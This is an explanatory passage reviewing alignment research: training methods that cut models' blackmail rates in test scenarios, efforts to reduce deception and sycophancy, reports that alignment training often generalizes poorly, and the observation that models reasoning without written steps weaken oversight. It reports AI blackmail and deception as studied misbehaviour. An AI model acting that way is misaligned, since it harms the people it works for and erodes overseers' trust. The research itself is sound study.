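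The topic of the training data was not enough to predict the result either. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the model was trained on the same dilemmas in the same format but without this rewriting, it took the bad option 19% of the time, hardly better than with no training.

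Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large, carefully built collection of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

About 12,000 of the stories showed characters with good mental health, who set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. These stories come closest to the hope behind research on human inductive biases, because the researchers reasoned that language models learn about character largely from human psychology, so a model that took on these habits might generalize as a psychologically healthy person would. Adding the stories cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. But Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind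 and ethical AIs might have worked just as well, so the reduction can't yet be attributed to human-like psychology.

More varied training data also helped. In one experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to training conversations that did not need them, and made the instructions more varied. The model's behaviour on the scenarios then improved faster, although the users' requests had not changed. This result fits the case for varied data and does not depend on the model resembling people.

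These experiments are good evidence that designers can steer a model's conduct, but weaker evidence that they can predict it. The researchers describe several of the successes as surprising. They found the best datasets by trying many versions, and accept that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict the methods' effects in new settings.

Good conduct also appeared to be tied to a particular character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe.

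Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging overall in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reporting that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, which came from older models and the methods that worked best after much trial and error. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of language models, now also aims to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

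The team also has a reason to look inside models as well as at what they write. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve, written reasoning may therefore provide less evidence for predicting what a model will do next.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic adds that the study did not check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

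The agents found these methods by proposing an idea, training a model for about half an hour and measuring the result. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each, produced weaker methods, and starting from the researchers' ideas did not help the agents. Trial and error can therefore steer generalization even when expert intuition poorly predicts what will work.

### Forecasting from a model's training history

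Developmental cognitive interpretability is a research agenda for replacing some of this trial and error with forecasts. Its premise is that the same good behaviour can come from different motives, which may lead to different actions after release. Its proponents want to describe a model by a few quantities that work like goals or preferences, and to learn how each stage of training changes them. They could then forecast the effect of an untried sequence of training stages.

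In their first experiment, small agents learned to find objects in a maze. Each object had one of 24 combinations of colour and shape. An agent first learned to seek one kind of object, such as black plus signs, and then another, such as red circles. In training it never had to choose between two objects. The researchers then put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it went to.

This resembles the dax problem, because an agent that has learned to seek red diamonds could be seeking any red object or any diamond. Agents trained on red diamonds often chose red objects, while those trained on blue crosses often chose crosses. An observer who assumed that the agents shared children's shape bias would have predicted the second result but not the first.

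The researchers gave each kind of object a score, v, for how strongly the agent prefers it. The probability that the agent chooses object i over object j is:

p(i over j) = exp(v_i) / (exp(v_i) + exp(v_j))

If i has a score of 2 and j has a score of 1, for example, the agent chooses i about 73% of the time. The 24 kinds of object form 276 pairs, and the 24 scores were enough to describe the agent's choices in all of them. The researchers also developed a way to predict the scores from the order and content of the training, and it worked for training sequences they had not used to fit it.

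This meets the definition of predictable generalization well, and the agents need not resemble people. The observer does have to learn what each stage of training does to this kind of agent. Similarly, the best forecast in the study by Hunter and colleagues came from giving other models the same training.

It is uncertain whether the approach will work for language models. It assumes that a few understandable quantities can capture the structure of their behaviour in new situations, and some evidence supports this assumption. It also assumes that researchers can predict those quantities from the training alone, and that what they learn from some models and training sequences will hold for others. Nobody has tested the last two assumptions directly in language models.

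The maze agents also had only two features they could learn to pursue, and all of them learned through rewards for reaching a goal. A language model goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and may act differently depending on small details of its instructions. In Hunter and colleagues' experiment, the side effects of teaching a trait through fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of teaching the same trait through reinforcement learning, so a forecast would need to account for how a model learned a trait as well as which trait it learned.
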